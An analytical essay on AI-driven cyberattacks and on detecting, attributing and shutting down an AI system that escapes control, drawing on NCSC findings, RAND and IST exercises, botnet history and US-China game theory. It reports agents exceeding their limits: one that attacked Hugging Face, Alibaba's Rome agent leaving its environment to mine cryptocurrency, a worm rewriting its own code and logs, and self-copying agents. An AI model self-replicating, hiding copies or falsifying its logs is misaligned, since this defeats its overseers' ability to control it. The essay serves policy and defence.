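So far, people have run most of the AI-assisted attacks in the news. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers combine free programs, which security professionals designed for testing their own networks, with open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The security firm Infrawatch has found such programs running on 8,105 machines. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the agency as saying that some incidents took services offline or breached systems.

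In these attacks, a person has to choose the target, start the tool, pay for the model and collect the money. Collecting the money has become a bottleneck. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports, citing Reuters, that when one American company offered to pay, its attackers told it to wait because they were too busy. The attacks stop if the police arrest the people or seize their servers. These attacks do not spread autonomously, and a rise in them is not a sign that a worm is coming.

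The NCSC's findings do, however, give some indication of how large *V* might be. The agency found that attackers were mostly getting in through default or leaked passwords, careless settings and poorly protected connections between programs, rather than through new flaws or known flaws that owners had failed to patch. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the agency's warning that AI tools can take minutes to find weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. These weaknesses are much like the careless mistakes that the Toronto team planted, which the worm's agent identified about as often as it identified published software flaws.

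### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software flaws are becoming easier to find, but fixing them still takes people, testing and sometimes a shutdown. Someone has to write the patch, then every owner has to learn of it, check that it doesn't break anything and install it. Attackers can also use the published advisory to learn where to look, and may exploit the flaw before owners repair it. Guan and colleagues cite one flaw from their experiment that attackers were exploiting within ten hours of its disclosure. A working attack on another was public before most versions of Linux had a patch.

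The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Large technology companies may manage that, but schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can need years to install patches and build defences, as Gulf News notes. Some machines will never get a patch. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes energy systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, and older industrial equipment that can't run modern security software.

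Defenders can use AI too. A British government project has used frontier models to search the government's own code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. But defenders can't act as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an automated action crashes the target, whereas a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems could lose those systems. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth" and expects automated defence to struggle to keep up unless organisations first work out which actions are safe to automate. In the spread model, the need for permission delays defenders in raising *g*, while attackers can raise *b* as soon as they have a better agent.

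### Amodei's forecast

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow AI development by a year or two so that safety work could catch up. He feared that a swarm of agents more capable than the one that had attacked Hugging Face, but with a similar disregard for limits, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over "the entire internet" with a "persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage in full, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) sets out his accompanying proposals.

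Amodei worried about what a swarm might be able to do by some point between March and September 2027. The damage would be at least 20 times that of NotPetya. He was describing a possible capability, so an uneventful 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

Many security professionals were scornful of the idea that AI agents could take over the internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Greg Notch of the security firm Expel calls the idea far-fetched and complains that nobody has shown how it would get from concept to reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security firm, considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because its networks and technologies are so varied, and asks what "take over" would mean in practice.

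The critics are right about the literal wording. In the spread model, a worm never holds more than *V*, and it holds less whenever anyone is cleaning up. Taking over the entire internet would require every machine to be vulnerable and every defender to give up. The word "persistent" is easier to defend, because a botnet persists as long as *b* stays above *g*, even if it holds only a small share of all machines, and Conficker survived for years.

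A botnet could also do great damage without taking over the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global effects. In July 2024, a faulty update from one such provider, the security firm CrowdStrike, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows.

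Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, makes a stronger objection. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at almost no cost, but AI agents need models and computing power. If they use a commercial model, its developer can monitor them and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the chips. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The Toronto worm weakens his point about open-weight models, because it was designed to run on its victims' chips at no cost to the attacker. But it still needs victims who have suitable chips, leave them vulnerable and don't notice the intrusion, so the need for computing power still limits such a worm, though less than Lee suggests.

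The British evidence also counts against the forecast, at least for now. The NCSC said in November that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). If ordinary precautions stop today's agents, organisations can shrink *V* with existing methods. However, the attacks succeeded because the victims had not followed good practice. The finding also describes cheap tools in the autumn of 2026. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, thinks the hardened network that the GPT-6 models broke into may have been more secure than many real ones. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, criminals could run models that capable on their own machines by mid-2027, which is within Amodei's period.

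A botnet that controls the whole internet by September 2027 seems very unlikely, but an adaptive worm that infects hundreds of thousands of poorly maintained machines and can't be completely removed seems possible by then. The most likely cause would be a person who built and released it, because no AI agent is known to have tried to spread on its own initiative outside staged tests.

### Power, water, transport and finance

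Almost everything known about damage to infrastructure comes from attacks that people directed. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believes that states were behind about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The agency also expects attackers to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on that infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.)

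A worm could harm a power company by reaching the equipment that opens and closes switches, or by disabling the office computers the company needs for billing, scheduling and communication. Reaching the switching equipment is harder, because it is specialised and good operators keep it on a separate network, but it can be more dangerous. Britain and EU member states say that Russia's security service was behind an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports this case and a warning from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, that similar automation controls dams, the sluice gates of water systems, factory lines and refrigeration. Recent attacks on the refrigeration of French supermarkets suggest that food supplies are also exposed.

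NotPetya did most of its damage by making ordinary computers unusable, which stopped Ukrainian banks and disrupted metro systems. In transport and finance, this may be enough to halt operations. An airline can't fly if it can't see its crew rosters, even if its aircraft work, and a bank can't safely make payments if it can't read its records. A worm that spread through software many firms share would hit them all at once, and they would compete for the same repair specialists.

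A rogue AI system may not do any of this. Anthony Aguirre, who takes the danger of escape seriously, told Gulf News that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack into a hospital, whereas people motivated by money or war do. A system that spread only to keep itself running would have some reason to leave its host computers working.

A self-spreading AI system could still do damage by accident, as the Morris worm did. Guan and colleagues report that some attempts in the Toronto experiment failed because the target had stopped responding properly, probably due to disruption by an earlier copy. The same disruption on a hospital's server could stop staff from reaching patient records. A system that took over powerful chips would also take them away from whatever their owner was using them for.

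### When owners cannot trust their machines

An intruder with administrator control can change what a computer reports about itself. In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm could rewrite its own code, and sometimes did, so the researchers didn't rely on its logs and also checked each machine from outside. Most companies have no such independent check. After a serious intrusion, the safe course is to erase each affected machine and rebuild it from a copy known to be clean. This can take weeks for a large organisation, and it requires that clean copies exist.

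An attack can cost a company more in lost business than in repairs. A 2025 cyberattack by human hackers on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused direct losses of more than $260 million and also hurt its suppliers, Boston 25 News reports. A worm that might still be present somewhere would add to such costs, because a company could not be sure it was safe to reconnect to its suppliers' machines.

People can also come to distrust machines that nobody has attacked. In November 2026 a series of failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said on television that an acquaintance in the technology industry suspected superintelligent AI, though Mullin was himself 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary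 causes: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. TechRadar attributes the outages to organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks. The published causes only partly support that explanation, but hurried updates can cause outages, as the CrowdStrike update showed.

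## Finding and shutting down an AI system that is loose

People responding to a computer intrusion have to notice it, identify it and its source, cut off the intruder, clean the machines and check that nothing is left. Gruetzemacher finds much the same sequence in recent proposals for dealing with an AI system outside human control. Different people can act at each step, and some of them may answer to a foreign government.

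### Noticing

While an agent runs on its developer's computers, the developer is best placed to notice trouble because it can read the agent's requests and written reasoning. After a full escape, the developer can no longer see either. The first sign would have to come from a victim, a network operator who sees odd traffic, or the owner of chips that are busy when they should be idle.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), no one was monitoring the agents in real time during the incidents of summer 2026. IST also doubts that Hugging Face was a typical victim. As an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, Hugging Face probably found the intruders sooner than a hospital or a small manufacturer would have. Agents that run on open-weight models are even harder to monitor.

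Even after someone notices an incident, it may be unclear whether to treat it as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, found that developers' safety frameworks do not agree on how to escalate a risk and that no clear threshold exists for an emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. That gives officials a reason to prepare, but an engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely still has to decide whether to report it to a supervisor or to a government ministry.

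### Identifying the model and whoever is behind it

Responders next need to know which model is running, who started it, and whether that person ordered what it did. The traces on a victim's machines are often poor evidence on all three questions.

Suppose a water company finds that an intruder used a stolen password, tried hundreds of commands a minute all night, worked through rented servers in four countries and copied some files. The intruder could be a criminal gang looking for something to ransom, an intelligence service, especially one posing as a gang, or an AI agent that somebody had given a harmless research task and that took the files because they helped with it. The speed suggests that software chose the commands, but investigators can't tell from it who started the software or why.

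Investigators usually look for human habits, such as working hours, language, reused code and a choice of targets that serves some government's interests. Agents weaken most of these clues because they work at any hour and can write new code for each target. Finding the model may not help either. A Chinese open-weight model on one of the rented servers would be weak evidence of China's involvement, because people all over the world use such models.

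The developer of a closed model has much better evidence, because it can match its records of the agent's requests to the victim's records, find the account and read the instructions. Those instructions are the best evidence of whether a person ordered the attack. If the developer is abroad, the victim's government has to ask for them, probably through the developer's government, and then decide whether to believe the answer. A state caught hacking could claim that its agent had acted unprompted, and outsiders couldn't easily disprove this without the developer's records. With an open-weight model, the records exist only if whoever ran the agent kept them, and investigators first have to find the machine it ran on.

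Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, tested how much the response to an attack depends on who is thought to be responsible. They ran an exercise four times at RAND, beginning in spring 2025, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They recognised that they could not do all three at once. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible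 and had spread worldwide. A president who had guessed China would have spent that week mobilising against a country whose help was now essential.

The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. These seem the sensible place to start, because nobody has to wait for an investigation before taking them.

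The exercises predict less reliably what a government would do, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and the designers deliberately emphasised loss of control. But the conflict between the responses doesn't depend much on who was playing.

The Institute for Security and Technology held an exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, along with hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards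 that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write.

IST ran another exercise in June and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that the two exercises confirmed a knowledge gap between AI researchers and policymakers, who often didn't know what loss of control could involve. IST has said more about the scenario than about participants' decisions, so its exercises are weaker evidence than RAND's about which responses would conflict.

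### The outages of November 2026

The American computer failures of November 2026 came within about a week, and officials had to explain them before engineers had finished investigating. Microsoft's email and messaging services went down in 70 countries on 12 November, for about 36 hours. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency had failures the following week.

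Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, relayed a theory on television on 16 November that programs that write and correct their own code were setting off a chain of changes that older systems couldn't handle. Although the theory referred to "super intelligence", this would be a side effect of using AI, not an attack by an escaped AI system. Mullin offered no technical evidence for the theory.

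The FAA's failure could easily have been mistaken for an attack, because flooding a network is a common way to attack one. Two sites where a contractor, L3Harris, had replaced routers flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, disrupting 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as saying two days later that technicians had done the same work thousands of times without such trouble. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the explanation L3Harris gave on 30 November, which was that two types of router were incompatible and a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse.

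The outages at other companies had different causes. Microsoft blamed rerouted traffic, reduced server capacity and a software bug that had gone unnoticed for months. Workday, which runs personnel systems for other companies, went down because a test of its emergency backup site accidentally connected that site to live databases, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. People had suspected a link with Microsoft's failure because of the timing.

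Some experts still found the coincidence suspicious. In the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the technology executive T.J. Marlin called pure chance "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, thought a common agent very unlikely but not impossible. Officials pointed to hurried repairs of old systems, a shared cause that would not involve an attacker. Some analysts found this plausible, but in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Vasant Dhar of New York University complained that nobody had fully explained what happened.

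The official account is probably broadly right, though it fits some failures better than others. Journalists also pay more attention to small failures after a big one, which makes a cluster look larger. No published evidence links any of the outages to an AI system acting on its own. But L3Harris needed 17 days to explain a fault in a network it ran, even though nobody was trying to deceive it, so a government that had to choose among the RAND players' responses within hours would have been guessing.

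### Cutting off access

If no developer can stop a loose AI system by cancelling an account, someone has to shut down or isolate the computers running it. The company that rents out a server can switch it off, and a network operator can block its traffic, but police can seize the server only if it is in their own country.

The quickest way to shut down a server abroad is often to ask the company that owns it. An American cloud company can shut down a machine it runs in Ireland without waiting for an Irish court. If the owner is a small foreign firm that doesn't answer, the victim's government has to ask the other country for legal assistance, which commonly takes months. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests. The United States is a member, but China and Russia are not. A warning line between governments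 could speed up the first call. But the replicating agents in Palisade's tests needed only 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, so even a helpful government might act too late.

Early action matters because, according to Gruetzemacher, a capable system that escapes depends for a short period on a few identifiable computers, and shutting down one data centre might be enough to stop it. Once copies are spread over many companies and countries, authorities might have to close whole cloud regions or cut sections of the network, which would do far more damage to everyone else. Gruetzemacher would automate only some of these measures. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow but none is resisting control, an automatic circuit breaker, like those that halt trading when stock markets fall, can separate them and be reset quickly. If a system is trying to defeat the response, Gruetzemacher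 prefers that officials authorise each step individually and keep it in place until they have checked the result. However, responders may not know at first which kind of event they face.

The players in RAND's exercises wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the US government could. They had no list of which systems to disconnect first, and no ready way to coordinate with the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate those systems.

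The hardest case is an open-weight model, because taking down the official download page would not affect the copies people already have. Companies and governments can still make it harder to find computers to run it on. Cloud companies can check who is renting powerful chips, close accounts that use stolen payment details, and warn one another about them. Governments can require records of who owns large clusters of chips, and track exports so that fewer chips end up with unknown owners. People who own suitable chips can also watch for computing jobs they didn't authorize.

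These measures reduce honest customers' privacy and add to their paperwork, and they work best against large models. A few hundred companies could keep a trillion-weight model out of most of the places where it could run, but no one could inspect every home computer that can hold a small one. Controlling chips would therefore limit the capability of the surviving copies more than their number, and that limit would weaken as small models improved.

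### Shutting down the internet, and other last resorts

Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. The options are shutting down the global internet, using specialised AI tools, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to create an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground.

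| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest network operators from routing traffic | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and industry | Many operators are outside the United States, and the system might find other routes |
| Disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Most people lose access to most services | Software can use the numerical addresses directly |
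| Disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | Whole regions may lose their connections; thousands of people at hundreds of sites must help | Private links and satellites remain |
| Release programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power | More self-spreading software on everybody's machines | A capable system might remove them |
| Release an AI system that hunts the rogue one | People might lose control of the hunter too | Limits that keep it under control might make it too weak |
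| Electromagnetic pulse | Enormous damage to electricity supplies, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield much of the equipment inside them |

Disabling the domain name system comes closest to something the United States could manage. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The system exists because people find numeric addresses hard to remember, so losing it would probably hurt human defenders more than the AI system they were fighting.

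An electromagnetic pulse looks like a poor way to shut down a loose AI system. A single nuclear explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres are often built much like that. Other nuclear powers could not tell the operation from a first strike unless someone had persuaded them beforehand that it wasn't one.

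Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. The AI tools seem more promising than the others, but they do not exist yet. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the system, and people would then have to organise removing it without the internet. Vermeer therefore recommends planning with other countries in advance, since joint local and national measures could do less damage than one state acting globally.

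A global shutdown would almost certainly do more harm than any rogue AI system that seems likely soon. The world economy produces a little over $300 billion a day, so a shutdown that prevented just a tenth of one day's output would cost about three times as much as the NotPetya attack. Vermeer left out more limited measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they lack global reach, but a government would be most likely to use these.

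### Cleaning machines across borders

Two earlier campaigns against botnets give some idea of how long international clean-up takes. Machines infected with the Conficker worm regularly checked internet addresses for new instructions, and the worm calculated these addresses from the date. In February 2009 Microsoft, other companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses announced a joint effort, later called the Conficker Working Group. The group worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them before the worm's makers could use them.

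The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The group then needed the help of registries around the world, and China's took part. Although the group was voluntary and had no legal powers, within weeks it had organised enough registries to keep the makers from regaining general control of the botnet.

Cleaning the infected machines went much worse. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million were still infected, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. If the number had fallen from about five million, a rough figure for the peak, then owners had cleaned or replaced about 24% of infected machines a year. That is less than 0.1% a day, compared with the clean-up rate of 25% a day in the earlier example of a spreading worm. (The comparison is somewhat unfair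 to the owners, who had little reason to hurry once the botnet was harmless.)

Police had more success with Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. German investigators began work on it in 2018. In January 2021 police from eight countries, including the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine, took over its servers, which had controlled more than 1.6 million machines in under a year. The machines were programmed to fetch updates from those servers, so they fetched a file from the police that cut them off from the criminals. On 25 April the file removed Emotet from the machines. Their owners did not have to do anything, but the file did not remove other malicious programs that Emotet had let in. By November 2021 criminals had built a new Emotet botnet.

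In both cases, it helped the defenders that the infected machines got their orders from elsewhere. Some self-spreading AI systems would have a similar weakness, like the single server behind Anthropic's test with household devices. But if each copy carried its own weights and made its own decisions, there would be no central server for the police to take over. Responders would have to find each machine separately, and in most countries they would need the owner's consent or a court order to change anything on it.

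### Confirming that no copy remains

Researchers could still count the machines infected with the Conficker worm years later because those machines kept contacting addresses that defenders controlled. Responders could not count copies of an AI system this way if the copies never reported to anyone, and would have to rely on the absence of new attacks to judge whether any were still running.

That absence is more reassuring if a surviving copy would be easy to notice. Suppose each active copy has a 20% chance of being noticed in any month. The chance that it goes unnoticed for a year is 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7%, so if 100 copies survived the clean-up, around seven would still be undiscovered a year later. For a copy stored on a disk and not running, the monthly chance may be close to zero, in which case a year without detections would be almost no evidence that the copy is gone.

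Gruetzemacher warns that a system could leave hidden copies that restart when the emergency measures end. This would take long preparation and skills that no known system has shown outside a laboratory. More likely, an owner would bring the system back by restoring a machine from a backup made after the infection. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted mode and checking them before reconnecting them. The most certain method is to replace the hardware or leave it disconnected for good, but few governments would accept this unless the damage were already catastrophic.

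If a rogue system runs on an open-weight model, responders can't remove every copy of the weights, because thousands of people hold them lawfully. They can only confirm that no copy is still running as part of the rogue system, by looking for its scaffold, stored instructions and stolen credentials. No single government can search all the machines where these might be. A government that ended its emergency measures would be relying on other governments' word that their networks were clean too.

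## The argument that rival powers share an interest in preventing escape

If a rogue AI system spread abroad, the United States and China would each have to take the other's word that no copy was still running. Several writers conclude that both governments have good reason to prevent an escape, though they agree on little else about AI. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), bases the case on self-preservation. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that states with very different world views have tackled common dangers before, and that seeing the same threat may be enough to bring them together.

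The case rests on five premises:

1. An AI system that got loose would cross borders.
2. It could come from either country's laboratories.
3. Neither government would gain from it.
4. No state can prevent or end such an escape alone.
5. If a government blamed another state for what the system did, a conflict could follow.

If all five are true, each government is safer when the other's laboratories are careful, though that doesn't mean either government will be careful itself.

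### Whether an escape would cross borders

Past worms crossed borders easily, and NotPetya even hit companies in Russia, its suspected source. Palisade's self-copying agent spread across four countries in under three hours, though on machines the researchers had prepared. An agent can also cause trouble abroad without escaping. For example, an agent that OpenAI could have switched off opened non-public files on an Australian government portal.

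China filters the traffic between its networks and the rest of the world, but this might not keep out a rogue AI system. The government built the filter mainly to block websites and services it dislikes, and companies that trade abroad need connections through it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm got in despite the filter and disrupted Chinese universities and petrol stations.

The harm would probably be uneven, however. A system based on a large model needs powerful chips, and the United States has more of them, so such a system could run in more places there. A government that expected to suffer less than its rival would have less reason to be careful.

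### Whose laboratory it would come from

All the well-documented attacks of 2026 involved American models. The closest Chinese case is Rome, the Alibaba agent that went outside its environment to mine cryptocurrency. These cases are weak evidence of which country is more careful, because American companies found several of theirs only by searching old records.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect both the United States and China to have very powerful AI, even if China's remains somewhat weaker. They argue that progress has come mainly from training larger models on more data, and from skilled researchers. China has the researchers, and American export controls on chips can delay its access to computing power but not prevent it. A lead in chips also produces a smaller lead in performance, because ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times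 the performance. The gap between the best Chinese and American models has been small since then, which supports their view.

However, each government may believe the danger lies with the other. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, suggests that Beijing probably worries most about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, since it believes it has its own companies under control. American officials worry about Chinese open-weight models. Governments that think this way will ask each other for restraint and offer little in return. Still, a government that distrusts its rival's laboratories has more reason to talk to that rival about safety than one that trusts them.

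One careless developer can also undo everyone else's caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to cases like this, where the least cautious actor determines the outcome. If ten laboratories each had a 2% chance of letting a dangerous system escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape would be about 18%. If nine of them then became perfectly safe while the tenth let its own risk rise to 20%, the overall risk would be slightly higher than before.

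### Who might gain from an escape

Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than any person. But they also cite a contrary scenario from Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggested in 2016 that a rogue system might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world.

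A state could gain from the escape of a rival's AI system even if the system didn't bargain with it, as long as the escape did little other harm. If a closed American model copied itself to a server in China, Chinese engineers could obtain weights that its developer had spent heavily to protect. A government that ran the model would be relying on a system that had already defied its developer, but having engineers study the stored weights without running them would be much less risky.

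A rival can also gain from smaller failures. For example, competitors could keep working while OpenAI paused its training for 11 days in September 2026. The premise is therefore convincing for a capable system that nobody can stop, but less so for incidents like those of 2026.

The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Party's core interest is to keep power, and under Xi Jinping it has cracked down on anyone it sees as a political threat, from Uyghurs and Tibetans to demonstrators in Hong Kong. The Center therefore expects Beijing to want to know how the United States intends to prevent such a system, out of "cold-blooded calculation" rather than altruism. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, because a party that governs partly through surveillance and censorship would have particular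 reason to fear a system inside its own networks that it could not direct.

The argument remains an inference about what Chinese leaders think. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to rely on public messages and successive revisions of rules. Fear for the Party's survival could also make China less careful. Brundage and Werner warn that if Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule at home, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that the United States does not intend to use AI to undermine the Party's authority. If the American government tried to frighten the Party with rogue AI while also threatening it with American AI, it would give the Party reasons both to slow down and to speed up.

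### Whether one state could manage alone

Once a rogue AI has spread worldwide, there is a strong case that the United States would need other countries' help, since Vermeer found no reliable way for it to stop such a system alone. But a government can do a great deal by itself to prevent escapes from its own laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic could have prevented most of the incidents of 2026 without help from China.

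Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead, partly for safety. He said a "healthy lead" would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment, devote extra work to alignment, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would then spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do this. The lead may also be too short. If the best Chinese models are still only about six and a half months behind, the United States could slow down by about half a year before losing its lead. The extra safety work could be valuable, but it would do nothing about an escape from somebody else's laboratory in that time.

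An agreement between the United States and China would cover the developers of nearly all of today's strongest models, but it would need more members later. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of those projects presumably had far too little computing power to be dangerous, but the amount needed falls as methods improve.

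### An accident that looks like an attack

The victim of a rogue AI system often can't tell who is behind it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how this could lead to conflict. One side's system gives a false warning or carries out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. With little time or information to check, the other side takes this for deliberate hostility and retaliates.

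States have been slow to retaliate for cyberattacks. The United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, one of the most expensive cyberattacks ever, and it responded with sanctions and criminal charges. A war over one unexplained intrusion therefore seems unlikely.

The danger is greater if people die or if a crisis is already under way. In RAND's exercise, the attack was deadly, and players who suspected China of launching it wanted to mobilise. Rendall and colleagues add that military AI gives leaders less time to decide, and that rivals could more easily misjudge the balance of power because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. They also note that Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An unexplained attack on American ports during a confrontation over Taiwan would be much harder to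 treat as an accident than the same attack at a calmer time.

This premise supports less demanding cooperation than the others do. Two governments can agree to warn each other of accidents while their companies compete as hard as ever. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who manages the AI relationship with China, said in November that talks should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

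### Why a shared danger may not be enough

A state gives up more by asking developers to slow down than by issuing a warning, and a simple game shows why two states might refuse to slow down even if they accepted every premise of the argument. Suppose each state chooses whether its laboratories will be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they stay level and get 5 each. If only one rushes, it takes the lead and gets 10, while the other falls behind and gets 0. The chance of an escape is 1% if both are careful, 5% if one rushes and 8% if both do. An escape reduces each state's payoff by *D*, whoever caused it.

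A state's average payoff is the value of its position minus the chance of an escape times *D*. For example, if both states are careful and *D* is 100, each gets 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 4.

| What the two states do | Payoff to this state | *D* = 100 | *D* = 150 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5 − 0.01*D* | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| This state rushes, its rival is careful | 10 − 0.05*D* | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
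| This state is careful, its rival rushes | 0 − 0.05*D* | −5 | −7.5 | −10 |
| Both rush | 5 − 0.08*D* | −3 | −7 | −11 |

At *D* = 100, each state does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Rushing yields 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and −3 instead of −5 against a rushing one. Both states therefore rush and end up with −3 each, although both would have had 4 if they had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An escape would harm both states equally, and the harm would be 20 times the value of parity. Both governments know all this, yet they accept an 8% chance of escape when they could have had 1%.

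At *D* = 150, each state does better by being careful if its rival is careful (3.5 against 2.5), but by rushing if its rival rushes (−7 against −7.5). This is a trust dilemma, in which mutual care and mutual rushing can both last. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. A state should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than one in three.

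At *D* = 200, a state does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. If the rival rushes, a careful state falls behind and gets −10, but rushing too would give it −11.

The change occurs because rushing always improves a state's position by 5, from 5 to 10 or from 0 to 5, while it adds four percentage points to the risk if the rival is careful and three if the rival is rushing. Rushing against a careful rival leaves the state worse off when 0.04*D* exceeds 5, or when *D* is above 125. Against a rushing rival, the threshold is about *D* = 167. A government weighs only the harm to itself from the part of the risk that its own choice adds.

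The numbers are invented, and real governments would disagree about all of them. If one government thought *D* was 100 and the other thought 200, the first would rush and the second would be careful. The chance of escape would be 5%, and the state that took the danger more seriously would fall behind.

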